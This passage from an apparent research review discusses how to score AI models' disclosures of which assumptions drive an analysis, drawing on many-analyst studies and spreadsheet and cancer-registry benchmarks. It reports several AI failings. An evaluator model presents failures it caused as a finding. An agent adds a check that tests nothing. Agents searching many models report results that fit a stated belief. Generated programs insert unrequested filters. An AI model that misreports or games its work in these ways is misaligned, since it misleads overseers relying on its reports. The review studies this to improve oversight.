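Among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues trace the spread to the number of control variables, the regression method, and how analysts calculated standard errors and combined different election years. In the referee data, analysts differed over the type of regression and how to allow for related observations. In the coding data, they differed over the structure of the model and how to handle zeros. The specification curves show these choices alongside the estimates but don't show how much of the spread each choice accounts for, so they don't provide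 a ranking for scoring a disclosure.

The personas strongly affected the conclusions. The share of analysts who judged the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the coding question. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search for support, while believing or doubting the hypothesis had a modest effect on its own. The auditor rejected over half the runs from the confirmation-seeking personas and a little over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

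The neutral persona's instructions required analysts to document every methodological choice, including exclusions and control variables. A careful reader of those reports could have listed the choices but couldn't have told which ones would reverse the sign of the result if changed. A sensitivity disclosure, which identifies those choices, is much more useful to an overseer than a full record of decisions like the decisions log that UK government analysts keep.

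Some undocumented choices make little difference. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's, and the choices they filled in did not change the conclusion.

### Repeating the same prompt

Analyses can differ even when the instructions stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine 12 annual files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's reappointment rate, and fit a line relating that rate to the department's number of appointments. The instructions were like those a manager might give a junior analyst. Cui and Alexander repeated the task ten times under each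 combination of settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

The slopes of the fitted lines differed in size and sign between runs and fell into distinct clusters. Cui and Alexander attribute this largely to data preparation. For example, some models skipped files or read the years differently. When two appointments had the same date, the sorting method determined which counted as the first. Models also differed in whether they kept records with no department name. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting that most strongly favours the most likely wording at each step.

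The runs' conclusions varied much less than their slopes. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst had, and only a few found effects large enough to suggest otherwise. A choice about tied dates could therefore be load-bearing for someone who planned to use the slope, even if it was irrelevant to someone who only wanted to know whether there was a clear relationship. The study covers a single task, and the models could not inspect the results and revise their code. An agent that can check its work might catch a skipped file, but it would still have to decide what to do with missing names.

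### Searching for a result

An agent that can revise its work can also try many analyses and report one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded this whole process. One of their four questions was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, which 42 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Each AI agent received a short statement of belief for or against immigration and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

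In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they searched and again when they picked what to report, reaching 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. Part of the gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

Belief may have mattered so little in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues because their analysts did not have to fit 100 models. The more analyses an agent tries, the more chances there are for its starting belief to affect the result.

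Reviewers caught few of these differences. Across all four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports, and a majority of a three-person human panel agreed for 31 of the 40 reports it examined. This is only moderate evidence that the analyses were sound, because the human reviewers often disagreed with one another and all the reviewers worked from summaries. But the summaries were about as detailed as a published paper, so ordinary readers would be no better able to spot the problem.

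Miao and colleagues pooled the analyses the agents had tried on the immigration question, including some from agents with no stated belief. After review, 4,392 remained, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Counting the immigrants already living in a country pushed estimates towards negative, and counting new arrivals pushed them towards positive. The central 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who took one such interval as the full uncertainty would have badly underestimated it.

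They then used the pool to ask how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is

m = 2 × min[ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) ]

where t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the pool. A p-value treats the analysis as fixed and imagines new data, whereas an m-value treats the data as fixed and imagines new analyses. One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03. This means that about 1.5% of the pool, or roughly 66 analyses, gave a result at least as negative.

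If the human teams' results had been random draws from the pool of AI agents' analyses, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues regard the excess as consistent with selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so people may get extreme results simply because they work differently. A pool built with another company's model gave similar m-values, so the result isn't specific to one model, though both models could have the same tendencies. An extreme result may also be correct, for instance if only one analyst noticed a serious flaw in the usual method.

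Still, a pool like this is useful for disclosure because it contains the alternatives, and this one cost only about $100. Many AI-generated analyses have no record of alternatives. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model that has run only one version of an analysis can only predict what would change the result.

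*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot of the same tests in which such an assumption went unnoticed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to evaluate other models, capped the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The cap was a load-bearing assumption, and a rerun with a higher cap would have tested it.

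### Published findings in finance

Human authors also leave decisive choices unreported. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to rebuild the main result of each of 324 papers and rerun it with defensible alternative choices. All the papers drew on natural experiments, such as a rule change that affected some firms but not others. The median paper involved 26 choices, and an agent selected four to eight of them to vary.

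Among the papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of the alternative analyses had the same sign as the published result, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. In 16% of these papers, a single choice decided the result. Gao and Xiao count a choice as decisive if the claim holds in at least half the analyses under one option and at most a tenth under another. The family's decision about the year with relatives would qualify, since the $600 budget falls short in three of the four estimates that exclude that year and in none of those that include it. In the finance papers, the most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome.

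Gao and Xiao also had an agent pick the four to six choices that most threatened each claim. The original authors had not mentioned 42% of these choices. This is probably the most direct estimate of how often readers aren't told about risky choices, but it relies on an agent's judgement of which choices were risky, and it comes from analyses by humans rather than AI.

The 25% figure probably makes the original findings look more fragile than they are. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, often without the original data or code, so some claims may have failed because the reconstruction was wrong. Among the reproduced claims, 41% of the alternative analyses supported the published result. These figures come from finance research and may not carry over to other fields.

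### Assumptions that every run shares

Comparing runs can reveal a load-bearing choice only if some runs make it differently. Suppose a choice between two options shifts the estimate by δ, whatever the other choices are, and a share p of the runs take the second option. If the runs make this choice independently of the others, it contributes

p(1 − p)δ²

to the variance of the estimates. A choice that shifts the estimate by 10 units contributes 25 if the runs split evenly, about 2 if one run in 50 differs, and nothing if they all agree. The choice matters just as much to the answer in every case. A multiverse analysis partly solves this problem, because it gives rare options a place alongside common ones, but somebody still has to list them.

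The runs in these experiments had much in common. For example, all the analysts working on one of Bertran and colleagues' questions had the same data and the same quantity to estimate, so the spread in their results does not show whether the data were representative or the quantity was the right one. Bertran and colleagues also warn that AI analysts may have inherited blind spots from their training data. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies, which helps only where the models' errors differ.

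Agreement between runs can therefore be misleading. If the health agency asked for 100 AI-generated estimates of its screening programme's effect, all of them might come out near 1,000 cases averted and fail to account for patients whose own doctors would have treated them anyway. A model scored only on how well its disclosure predicted the spread between runs could get a perfect score without mentioning those patients.

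## How can a model's disclosure be scored against ground truth?

When a model writes out the analysis behind a number, an evaluator can rerun that analysis with changed assumptions and score the disclosure against the results. If the model gives an estimate without writing out an analysis, the evaluator can rerun only the model itself. The financial benchmarks that come closest to grading disclosures use an AI judge that reads the finished work but does not rerun it with changed assumptions.

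### The evaluation step by step

The health agency's screening programme can serve as a test case. The agency estimates that the programme would avert 1,000 cases, and it will fund the programme if the figure is above 400. The evaluation has six steps:

1. Fix the analysis and the decision, which here are the one-line formula and the choice to fund or not at a bar of 400 cases.
2. List the assumptions, including any analytic choices behind the inputs and any factors the formula omits, such as treatment by patients' own doctors.
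3. Give each assumption a defensible range, or a set of defensible alternatives, without consulting the model.
4. Rerun the analysis with those alternatives, alone and in combination. Record each assumption's share of the variance, the size of each change and whether the recommendation reverses.
5. Match each statement in the model's disclosure to an assumption on the list.
6. Compute the scores.

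The list in step 2 limits what the evaluation can detect. Evaluators can make sure the list includes at least one omission by taking a complete analysis and deleting a term before the model sees it. If the model writes the analysis itself, they can compare its work with a version written by experts.

The evaluator, not the model, has to set the range over which each assumption is varied, because the ranges affect which assumptions count as load-bearing. Otherwise, a model that omitted prevalence from its disclosure could give it a narrow range, and the reruns would then show that prevalence hardly mattered.

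Rerunning also requires an analysis whose results are calculated from its inputs. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, describes a workbook in which Claude's Excel add-in had typed in the revenue figures as plain numbers instead of calculating them from orders and prices. Anyone who changed the price would see revenue stay the same, and might conclude that the price was unimportant.

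Matching a model's statements to assumptions needs a strict rule, because a vague statement can seem to cover almost anything. For example, "Epidemiological inputs are uncertain" should not count as naming prevalence. A statement could reasonably count as a match only if a reader could tell from it what to change in the analysis. Two people can apply this rule separately, without knowing which model wrote the disclosure, and then compare their matches.

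### Three disclosures, scored

Suppose three models each write a disclosure for the agency. The first disclosure lists the population and the treatment effect, in that order, as the main factors behind the result. The second lists only prevalence. The third lists twelve caveats in no particular order. Four are the population, prevalence, the treatment effect and the chance that patients get treatment elsewhere, and the other eight are matters such as staff turnover and data-entry mistakes.

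The simplest score is recall, weighted by each assumption's share of the variance:

recall = sum of the variance shares of the assumptions named

On the logarithmic scale, prevalence accounts for 71% of the variance in the agency's estimate, the effect for 28% and the population for 0.5%. A disclosure that names the population and the effect therefore scores 29%, and one that names prevalence scores 71%. The twelve caveats score 100%, although an overseer who read them would not know which to check first. A model trained to maximise this score would learn to list as many assumptions as possible, because an extra item can raise the score but never lower it.

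A length limit fixes this. If only the first two items count, the other two disclosures keep their scores, while the twelve caveats score 17% on average over all possible orders, because each assumption has a two-in-twelve chance of being in the first two. The best two-item disclosure, prevalence and the effect, would score over 99%. The evaluator could instead deduct a fixed amount per item, but any deduction below about 2.6 percentage points would still put the twelve caveats ahead of prevalence alone.

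The weights have to add up to 100%, so the evaluator can use total Sobol indices only after rescaling them. Without rescaling, the twelve caveats in this example would have a recall of 113%.

Rank correlation measures whether the disclosure puts the assumptions in the right order. Spearman's version, for n assumptions without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between an assumption's place in the disclosure and its true place. It runs from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. The true order here is prevalence, effect, population. The disclosure that names the population and then the effect leaves prevalence last, so it scores −1. Naming prevalence alone scores 0.87 if the other two inputs tie for second place. The twelve caveats have no order to score.

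With three assumptions, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of a perfect correlation, so an evaluator would need to average over many analyses. The measure also treats mistakes at the top and bottom of the list alike. Swapping prevalence with the effect lowers the score to 0.5, and so does swapping the effect with the population, but only the first swap would lead the overseer to check the wrong assumption first. In a model like CovidSim, where three of the 19 inputs tested accounted for half or more of the variance, the score could depend mostly on the order of the other 16.

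A disclosure should also state how strongly the result depends on each assumption, and the evaluator can check this with

size error = |ln(predicted result / actual result)|

The error is zero for a perfect prediction and about 0.69 for one that is off by a factor of two. Suppose the prevalence disclosure also includes a prediction of about 300 averted cases at a prevalence of 1.7%. The rerun gives 333, so the error is 0.11. If the population-and-effect disclosure also includes a prediction of 900 cases at an effect of 10%, the error is 0.59, because the rerun gives 500. The evaluator can treat silence about an assumption as a prediction of no change, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by giving no figures. Under this rule, with each input moved to the low end of its range, the average errors are 0.30 for the prevalence disclosure, 0.59 for the population-and-effect disclosure and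 0.63 for the twelve caveats.

### Would this change reverse the recommendation?

The most useful prediction for an overseer making a decision is whether a given change would reverse the recommendation. After collecting the disclosure, the evaluator can ask the model for the probability that each change would reverse it, and score the answers with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

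The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common example. If a model gives a probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the recommendation reverses and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a model that believes the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy. This would not hold if the evaluator used the plain distance between p and o. A model that was 70% sure of a reversal would then get its best expected score by claiming to be 100% sure.

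Suppose the models give these probabilities of reversal at the bar of 400:

| Change | Reverses? | Population-and-effect model | Prevalence model | Twelve-caveat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence falls to 1.7% | Yes | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Effect falls to 10% | No | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Population falls to 91,000 | No | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who knows only that one change in three reverses the recommendation, and so answers 33% every time, would score 0.22, which is better than the twelve-caveat model. The population-and-effect model does much worse than either because it is confident about the wrong inputs.

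The questions should include combinations of changes. With the bar at 250, the recommendation reverses only if prevalence and the effect both fall, so a model asked only about single changes could get a perfect score by answering 0% each time.

Omitted factors need a separate score because variance shares can miss them completely. If the agency knew exactly how many patients would get treatment elsewhere, that factor would have no variance, even if including it reversed the recommendation. Asking the model for a probability doesn't help much either, because the question reveals the factor and the model then only has to do the arithmetic. The evaluator can instead record whether the original disclosure mentioned any omitted factor that would reverse the recommendation.

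Only the twelve-caveat disclosure mentions treatment elsewhere. An overseer with time to check two of its caveats at random would have a one-in-six chance of checking that one. The other disclosures offer no such chance, which is a reason not to let a length limit exclude everything the calculation leaves out. The evaluator could allow two items for assumptions in the calculation and one for an omission.

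### Unwritten estimates and counterfactual simulatability

For unwritten estimates, an evaluator can measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for explanations in ordinary language. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation misled the observer about how the model answers such questions.

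Chen and colleagues use two measures. Precision is the share of the observer's predictions that match the model's answers:

precision = correct predictions / changed questions the observer can answer from the explanation

Generality is one minus the average similarity between those changed questions. It matters because an explanation can be precise but cover only a narrow set of cases. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" supports predictions about fewer kinds of question than "humans do not eat meat". Using precision and generality together serves a similar purpose to measuring recall with a length limit, since neither a vague explanation nor a very narrow one scores well on both.

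GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, chose the better of two replies to a post, and explained their answers. For each explanation, a language model wrote six or ten changed versions of the question. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using common sense only where the explanation didn't address something. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no, although its explanation implied yes.

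Precision was about 80% on the yes-or-no questions. To check the method, the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. How plausible people found an explanation was unrelated to its precision, so training a model to write explanations that people like may do little to make those explanations accurate. The models tested are old, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the method does not depend on the model.

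A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The right comparison is an observer who sees the same input without the explanation and predicts the same answers:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, with the explanation that this depends on the committee chair's support. An observer who read the explanation would predict that the model would give a lower figure if the chair opposed the bill, but so would anyone who knew how committees work. If observers get 80% of such predictions right with the explanation and 78% without it, the explanation has improved accuracy by only two percentage points. Observers with and without the explanation have to answer the same questions, since an explanation could otherwise seem useful just because it applies to easy ones.

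For numerical estimates, the observer can predict the new number, and the evaluator can measure how far off the prediction is. To allow for chance variation, the evaluator should ask both the original and the changed question several times and compare the averages. A high score would show only that the disclosure describes the model's behaviour. For example, accurately disclosing that a forecast ignores the size of the government's majority would not make the forecast any better.

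### Grading by rubric

Many reports are published without their calculations, so readers can't rerun them. The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge applies to the finished work.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) compared AI-written research on company shares with reports by professional analysts. They collected 100 professional reports from two firms on 25 large US companies, then had four commercial research agents write reports on the same companies in each firm's format. GPT-5 graded the quality of each report's assumptions from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

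The judge's instructions cover whether the assumptions are explicit, justified, specific, consistent and stress-tested. A report with no sensitivity or scenario analysis of its main drivers can get no more than "fair", a 2. For "good", it needs quantified sensitivities for at least two or three of them. These were the average grades for assumptions:

| Author | Firm A's format | Firm B's format |
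|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Grok | 1.70 | 1.32 |
| Perplexity | 1.90 | 1.28 |
| Professional analysts | 1.91 | 1.64 |

No group averaged above "fair", and Gemini did slightly better than the professionals. This is odd, because Haque and colleagues say that professional analysts routinely give optimistic and pessimistic cases with figures, while the agents consistently give a single number. One professional report valued a share at $175 if regulators damaged the company's search business and $266 if its dominance continued. A corresponding AI report gave a price target of $210 and no meaningful range. The professionals may have lost marks on other criteria, such as justification, but the average grades don't show which.

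The larger problem is that the judge grades only what the report contains, and nothing in its instructions tells it to recompute a sensitivity. Suppose the health agency's report included this table:

| Input varied | Cases averted in the report | Cases averted when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 333–3,000 | 909–1,100 |
| Prevalence | 909–1,100 | 333–3,000 |
| Effect | 500–2,000 | 500–2,000 |

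The report has swapped the first two rows, so an overseer who relied on it would check the population and ignore prevalence. It still meets the rubric's criteria by giving explicit ranges and quantified results for three drivers. A careful judge might notice the error in such a simple formula, but would be unlikely to notice one in a company valuation whose formulas are not in the report. A rerun would catch the error in either case.

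The judge's instructions include looking for contradictions, which can reveal some errors. In one AI report, the assumed revenue growth was 8% a year, but the report's table implied 9.9%. But a wrong sensitivity table may not contradict anything else in the report.

Haque and colleagues checked the GPT-5 judge against human experts, and the two agreed on 80% of comparisons across all four qualities. Because the experts worked from the same guidance as the judge, this is evidence that GPT-5 applies the rubric much as experts do. It doesn't show whether either would notice a wrong sensitivity figure.

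### MBABench

The MBABench benchmarks grade spreadsheets, so their judges can at least see the formulas. For the original version, Yen and colleagues took tasks from financial modelling competitions and a training course. An AI judge compared each workbook with a reference solution and graded its accuracy, formulas and formatting. The accuracy grade covered sensitivity and scenario tables, including whether the agent had completed the scenario analyses the task required. The best average score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones, but these scores cover the whole rubric, not the scenario analyses alone.

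The judge agreed with 92% of 408 expert annotations. It also caught some errors that a comparison of final answers would have missed. In one workbook, a formula added the wrong four quarters but happened to give the expected number. Such an error could matter a great deal in a sensitivity analysis, because changing an input might make the formula give the wrong number.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 new tasks and 129 criteria written for MBABench-2.0. Seven criteria, with 7% of the total weight, concern assumptions. They cover whether the assumptions are in one place, appear only once, and have clear labels, units and sources, and whether the spreadsheet uses named cells and a single starting date. None covers which assumptions matter most. An agent could get full marks on these seven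 criteria with a perfectly organised list of 300 assumptions, without indicating that the result depends on two of them.

Another criterion requires the agent to produce every output the task specifies, which would include a sensitivity table if the task called for one, but it doesn't require those outputs to be correct. A program separately compares the agent's answers to set questions with the correct ones, but this would detect a wrong figure in a sensitivity table only if one of the questions covered it.

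The criterion closest to a rerun is that the workbook should still function under extreme but plausible inputs, such as half the revenue. Even for this criterion, the judge only reads the formulas and works out whether they would break, without changing the inputs. Across all its criteria, the judge missed 11% of the violations that experts found in 12 workbooks.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks. Its work also shows that an agent can include a check that tests nothing. In one workbook, it set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average.

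A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the workbook behind it can be rerun with different inputs either. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork, correctly answered all 130 questions in one task about a company's finances. But Poeltl and colleagues found that the workbook it built broke when key inputs changed substantially. An evaluator could penalise a model for disclosing a sensitivity correctly if they used that workbook as ground truth.

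When the calculation behind a sensitivity table is available, a program can rerun it to check the figures, so there is little reason to have a judge guess whether they are right. Rubrics are still useful for things a rerun can't measure, such as whether the cited source supports a prevalence of 5% or whether a reader could understand the disclosure.

### Are the ranges and the list objective?

Executed ground truth is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. If the agency had a good prevalence survey, the effect would account for most of the variance. A disclosure that named the population and the effect would then score 75%, and one that named prevalence would score 25%, which reverses their ranking even though neither disclosure has changed.

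Experts may disagree about the ranges, which is a serious objection to any single score, but evaluators can measure how much it matters. Several experts can set ranges separately, and the evaluator can recompute the scores under each set. If prevalence ranks first under every set, the disagreement doesn't affect which answer is correct. If the top input changes from set to set, the case has no settled answer, and the evaluator should drop it or accept either answer. The evaluator also has to decide whether to show the model the ranges. Showing them tests only whether the model can work out how they affect the result, while withholding them also tests whether it can judge how uncertain each input is. Mixing the two kinds of test would make a low score hard to interpret.

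The list of assumptions may be incomplete, which causes a similar difficulty. If the evaluator had not thought of treatment elsewhere, a disclosure that mentioned it would receive no credit and use up one of its places, so the protocol would penalize the model for disclosing a valid assumption. To avoid this, reviewers can examine every statement that matches nothing on the list, add the valid ones, rerun the analysis and rescore all the disclosures. Even then, a recall of 100% means only that the disclosure covered every known assumption.

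### Why disclose what a program can compute?

For many explicit analyses, the model's own disclosure is unnecessary because a program can compute the right one. An overseer who has the spreadsheet, a complete list of assumptions and agreed ranges should run a sensitivity analysis. The model could still help by suggesting what to vary, but its disclosure of which input matters most would add little.

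Scoring disclosures on cases where the load-bearing assumptions can be computed is useful because those cases can serve as a proxy for ones that are hard to check. Overseers also receive forecasts with no calculation behind them, reports without their spreadsheets, and simulations that take too long to rerun thousands of times. Developers could train and test models on the computable cases, then use them on the others with some idea of how often their disclosures are right.

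This reply depends on the skill transferring from explicit analyses to unwritten estimates, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. A model can do well on explicit analyses by reading the formula or running its own sensitivity analysis, and neither is possible for an unwritten estimate. It may also learn only which assumptions usually matter, and so wrongly flag prevalence for a screening programme that has a good prevalence survey. And the assumptions whose effects are easiest to compute are mostly parameters, so a model trained on them could become very good at ranking inputs without getting better at noticing missing ones.

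Evaluators can test for some of this by holding back whole types of analysis from training and by including pairs of cases that look alike but have different answers, such as the agency's estimate before and after the survey. They can also have a model produce an explicit analysis, hide the calculation, and ask a second model what the result depends on. This imitates a report that arrives without its spreadsheet, but the evaluator can still check the answer. For forecasts that never had a calculation, the evaluator would need to train on computable cases and then measure whether the gain in counterfactual simulatability improves on the forecasts too.

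## Can models find the decisive assumptions in an analysis written out as code or a spreadsheet?

Current models can rebuild a published analysis, change one choice at a time and report how the result changes. They are much less reliable at judging which changes a competent analyst would accept, and different models list different choices as decisive. Nobody has measured how many decisive choices they miss. The evidence comes from code and summary statistics. The spreadsheet benchmarks use rubrics to grade finished workbooks, so they don't show whether a model can rerun a workbook to find its decisive assumptions.

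### SEER-Repro

The fullest test so far uses cancer statistics. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, collected 20 published papers that rely on SEER, a US registry of cancer cases, along with the data and manuals needed to repeat them. They call the collection SEER-Repro. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Reproduce the findings. An agent writes and runs code to recompute each claim, such as the average age at diagnosis of a particular cancer. A number counts as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published one.
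2. Select analytic choices. A model lists the choices behind the findings that reproduced in full, such as which patients to include, and keeps up to 20 per paper. It does this before anyone runs an alternative.
3. Propose alternatives. The model suggests one or two defensible alternatives for each choice, and a separate model call reviews whether they are scientifically justified.
4. Execute them. A coding agent reruns the original analysis to check that it still gives the original result, then changes one choice and keeps the rest fixed. It saves both outputs and the exact difference in the code.
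5. Grade the consequence. If the change alters a stated finding, a model scores it from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 means that the number moves but its interpretation doesn't, and 7 to 9 means that a main conclusion reverses, loses its support or needs a major qualification.

The agents did the mechanical part of the job fairly well, reproducing 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Of the 420 claims they failed to reproduce, 251 failed because of data problems, mostly because the original data were no longer available. The agents' own mistakes caused only 48 failures, about 2% of all the claims.

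Liu and colleagues tested the robustness of the 579 findings that reproduced in full. They ran the pipeline with four models and asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to look for consequential choices using their own methods. Between them, the six AI analysts flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as depending on a choice with a score of 7 to 9.

### False alarms and disagreement

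A high score means only that a model judged the change important. A coauthor with medical training and knowledge of SEER examined ten of the high-scoring results and, in nine, found no defensible alternative that produced a consequential change. The tenth is still unresolved.

In the most dramatic case, a paper on bone cancer reported that death rates in the 2000s and 2010s were not significantly lower than in the 1990s. The pipeline replaced the registry's own "Bones and Joints" category with a set of codes for tumour location. This added 3,974 records, and the improvement became significant in both decades. The change got a score of 9, but the reviewer judged the new selection less defensible than the original because the added records changed which disease the paper was about. Rerunning the code could show that the choice of records affected the result, but not that the alternative was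 reasonable.

One other case failed for the same reason, and the remaining seven offered only limited qualifications. In one, an agent objected that a paper had treated statistically insignificant results as evidence that patients faced no extra risk of other cancers. The objection was fair, but the paper already included caveats. In the open case, a paper attributed a rise in melanomas of the head and neck mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity. An agent compared the nasal and non-nasal trends directly and found no significant difference. The paper may have overstated its case, or the data may just be noisy.

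Ten cases and one reviewer are weak evidence. Even if the ten were a random sample with no confirmed problems, up to about a quarter of the high-scoring results could still be real. A shortlist of 55 findings is also much quicker to check than the full 579, but an overseer should expect most of the alarms to be false.

The analysts also disagreed with one another, and 41 of the 55 findings were each flagged by only one of them. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different analysts find different consequential choices. That may be partly right, but false alarms scattered at random would produce the same pattern, and the expert review suggests that many of these findings were false alarms. Changing the set-up also changed the findings a great deal, even with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 5 findings in the pipeline and 26 when it worked freely in Codex, and the counts for each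 paper show that at most two findings could be on both lists.

If the flags are mostly correct, each of the six analysts probably missed many decisive choices, since each found a different handful. Liu and colleagues did not measure missed assumptions, because nobody has a correct list to compare with. Their pipeline also tests one choice at a time, so it would miss pairs of choices that reverse a conclusion only in combination. Evaluators could measure some of the misses by planting a decisive choice in a sound analysis and counting how often the analysts find it.

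This limits what the study shows about medical research. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 20 papers are highly robust to the alternatives they tested. They also had two agents answer each paper's research question from scratch, and found no contradiction with the central conclusions in the 39 reports they could compare. By contrast, when Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the television question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. But many of the cancer findings are simple counts and rates, which give an analyst fewer choices to make, and the robustness test excluded findings that failed to reproduce.

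### Choices that nobody requested

People have to find an assumption in a program before they can vary it. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) developed a method for this called quantity-grounded semantic differencing. They tested it on programs that language models wrote to analyse particle collisions.

The user writes a task card listing the collisions to keep and the quantities to compute. After one model has written the program, a model called the tracer finds the code that implements each item on the card and follows the variables back to the raw data. For "the leading photon", it might report that the program took the first entry in a sorted list, that the list contained only photons that had passed certain cuts, and that those photons came from the collision record, with line numbers for each step. Another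 model, the critique, compares this account with the card and lists any mismatches or hidden assumptions. For the health agency's estimate, the method would trace the 1,000 averted cases back to the 5% prevalence, and from there to the survey file and any line that dropped respondents.

The tracer is fairly accurate about what the user requested. Hammad and Nojiri audited 1,303 items from 50 runs with a small model of 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They found 40 errors, not counting those in the exact boundaries of cuts, which they assessed separately. Of the 40, 28 were claims about code that didn't exist. They also looked at 31 cases where a program implemented a requested item wrongly. The tracer exposed all 31, while the critique detected only 20.

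It did much worse with choices that nobody had requested. One card specified a plot of a particle's mass between 100 and 250 GeV, a unit of energy. In nine of ten runs, the program used the plot's range as a filter and discarded every collision outside it. Those runs kept 1,205 collisions, compared with 1,777 in the run without the filter. Neither the tracer nor the critique detected the filter in any of the nine runs. Three runs on a revised card contained a different unrequested filter. The tracer missed it in all three, while the critique identified it fully in one run and partly in another. This is probably because the tracer starts from the items on the card, and no item leads to a filter that the user never mentioned.

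Comparing runs would not have helped much either, because nine of the ten agreed on 1,205 and the one that followed the instruction would have looked like the mistake. A larger model added the filter in all ten of its runs. Deleting each filter in turn and rerunning the program would have worked better, because removing the added filter would have raised the number of collisions by almost half. Rewriting the card also removed the discrepancy, but partly because the new card asked for the filter.

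Hammad and Nojiri also had a model read the task cards before anyone wrote code and list the choices the cards left open. With no limit on length, it listed about eight candidates per run. When it could report only the three most important, it dropped several that the researchers had picked out as benchmark issues. For example, the card for the top-quark analysis didn't specify which jets (sprays of particles) to include in two of the totals. These two choices appeared in six and five of the ten unlimited lists, respectively, and in none of the short ones. Of the 208 items on the short lists, 143 concerned choices that the cards had already settled.

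The model was small, so a stronger one might rank the choices better. But when the analysis is written out as code or a spreadsheet, the model can list every choice it finds and a program can rank them.

### Confounders that nobody measured

A model can't vary some assumptions by editing the code, because the data it would need don't exist. Studies that compare smokers with non-smokers, for example, usually assume there is no unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both who smokes and who falls ill.

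The E-value measures how strong such a factor would have to be to explain away the result entirely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

and for a ratio below 1 the analyst first takes its reciprocal. One study estimated that people who had ever smoked had 2.132 times the risk of pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The E-value is 3.69, so an unmeasured factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.69 with both smoking and fibrosis to account for the whole association. This works much like a switching value for a factor that the analysis omits.

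Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, asked four models to calculate 11 E-values from four published studies, without giving them the formula. The models also had to rate the possibility that unmeasured confounding explained away each result as unlikely, possible or highly likely.

| Model | Correct E-values | Errors | Unlikely / possibly / highly likely |
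|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 mini | 11 of 11 | None | 2 / 7 / 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 11 of 11 | None | 2 / 5 / 4 |
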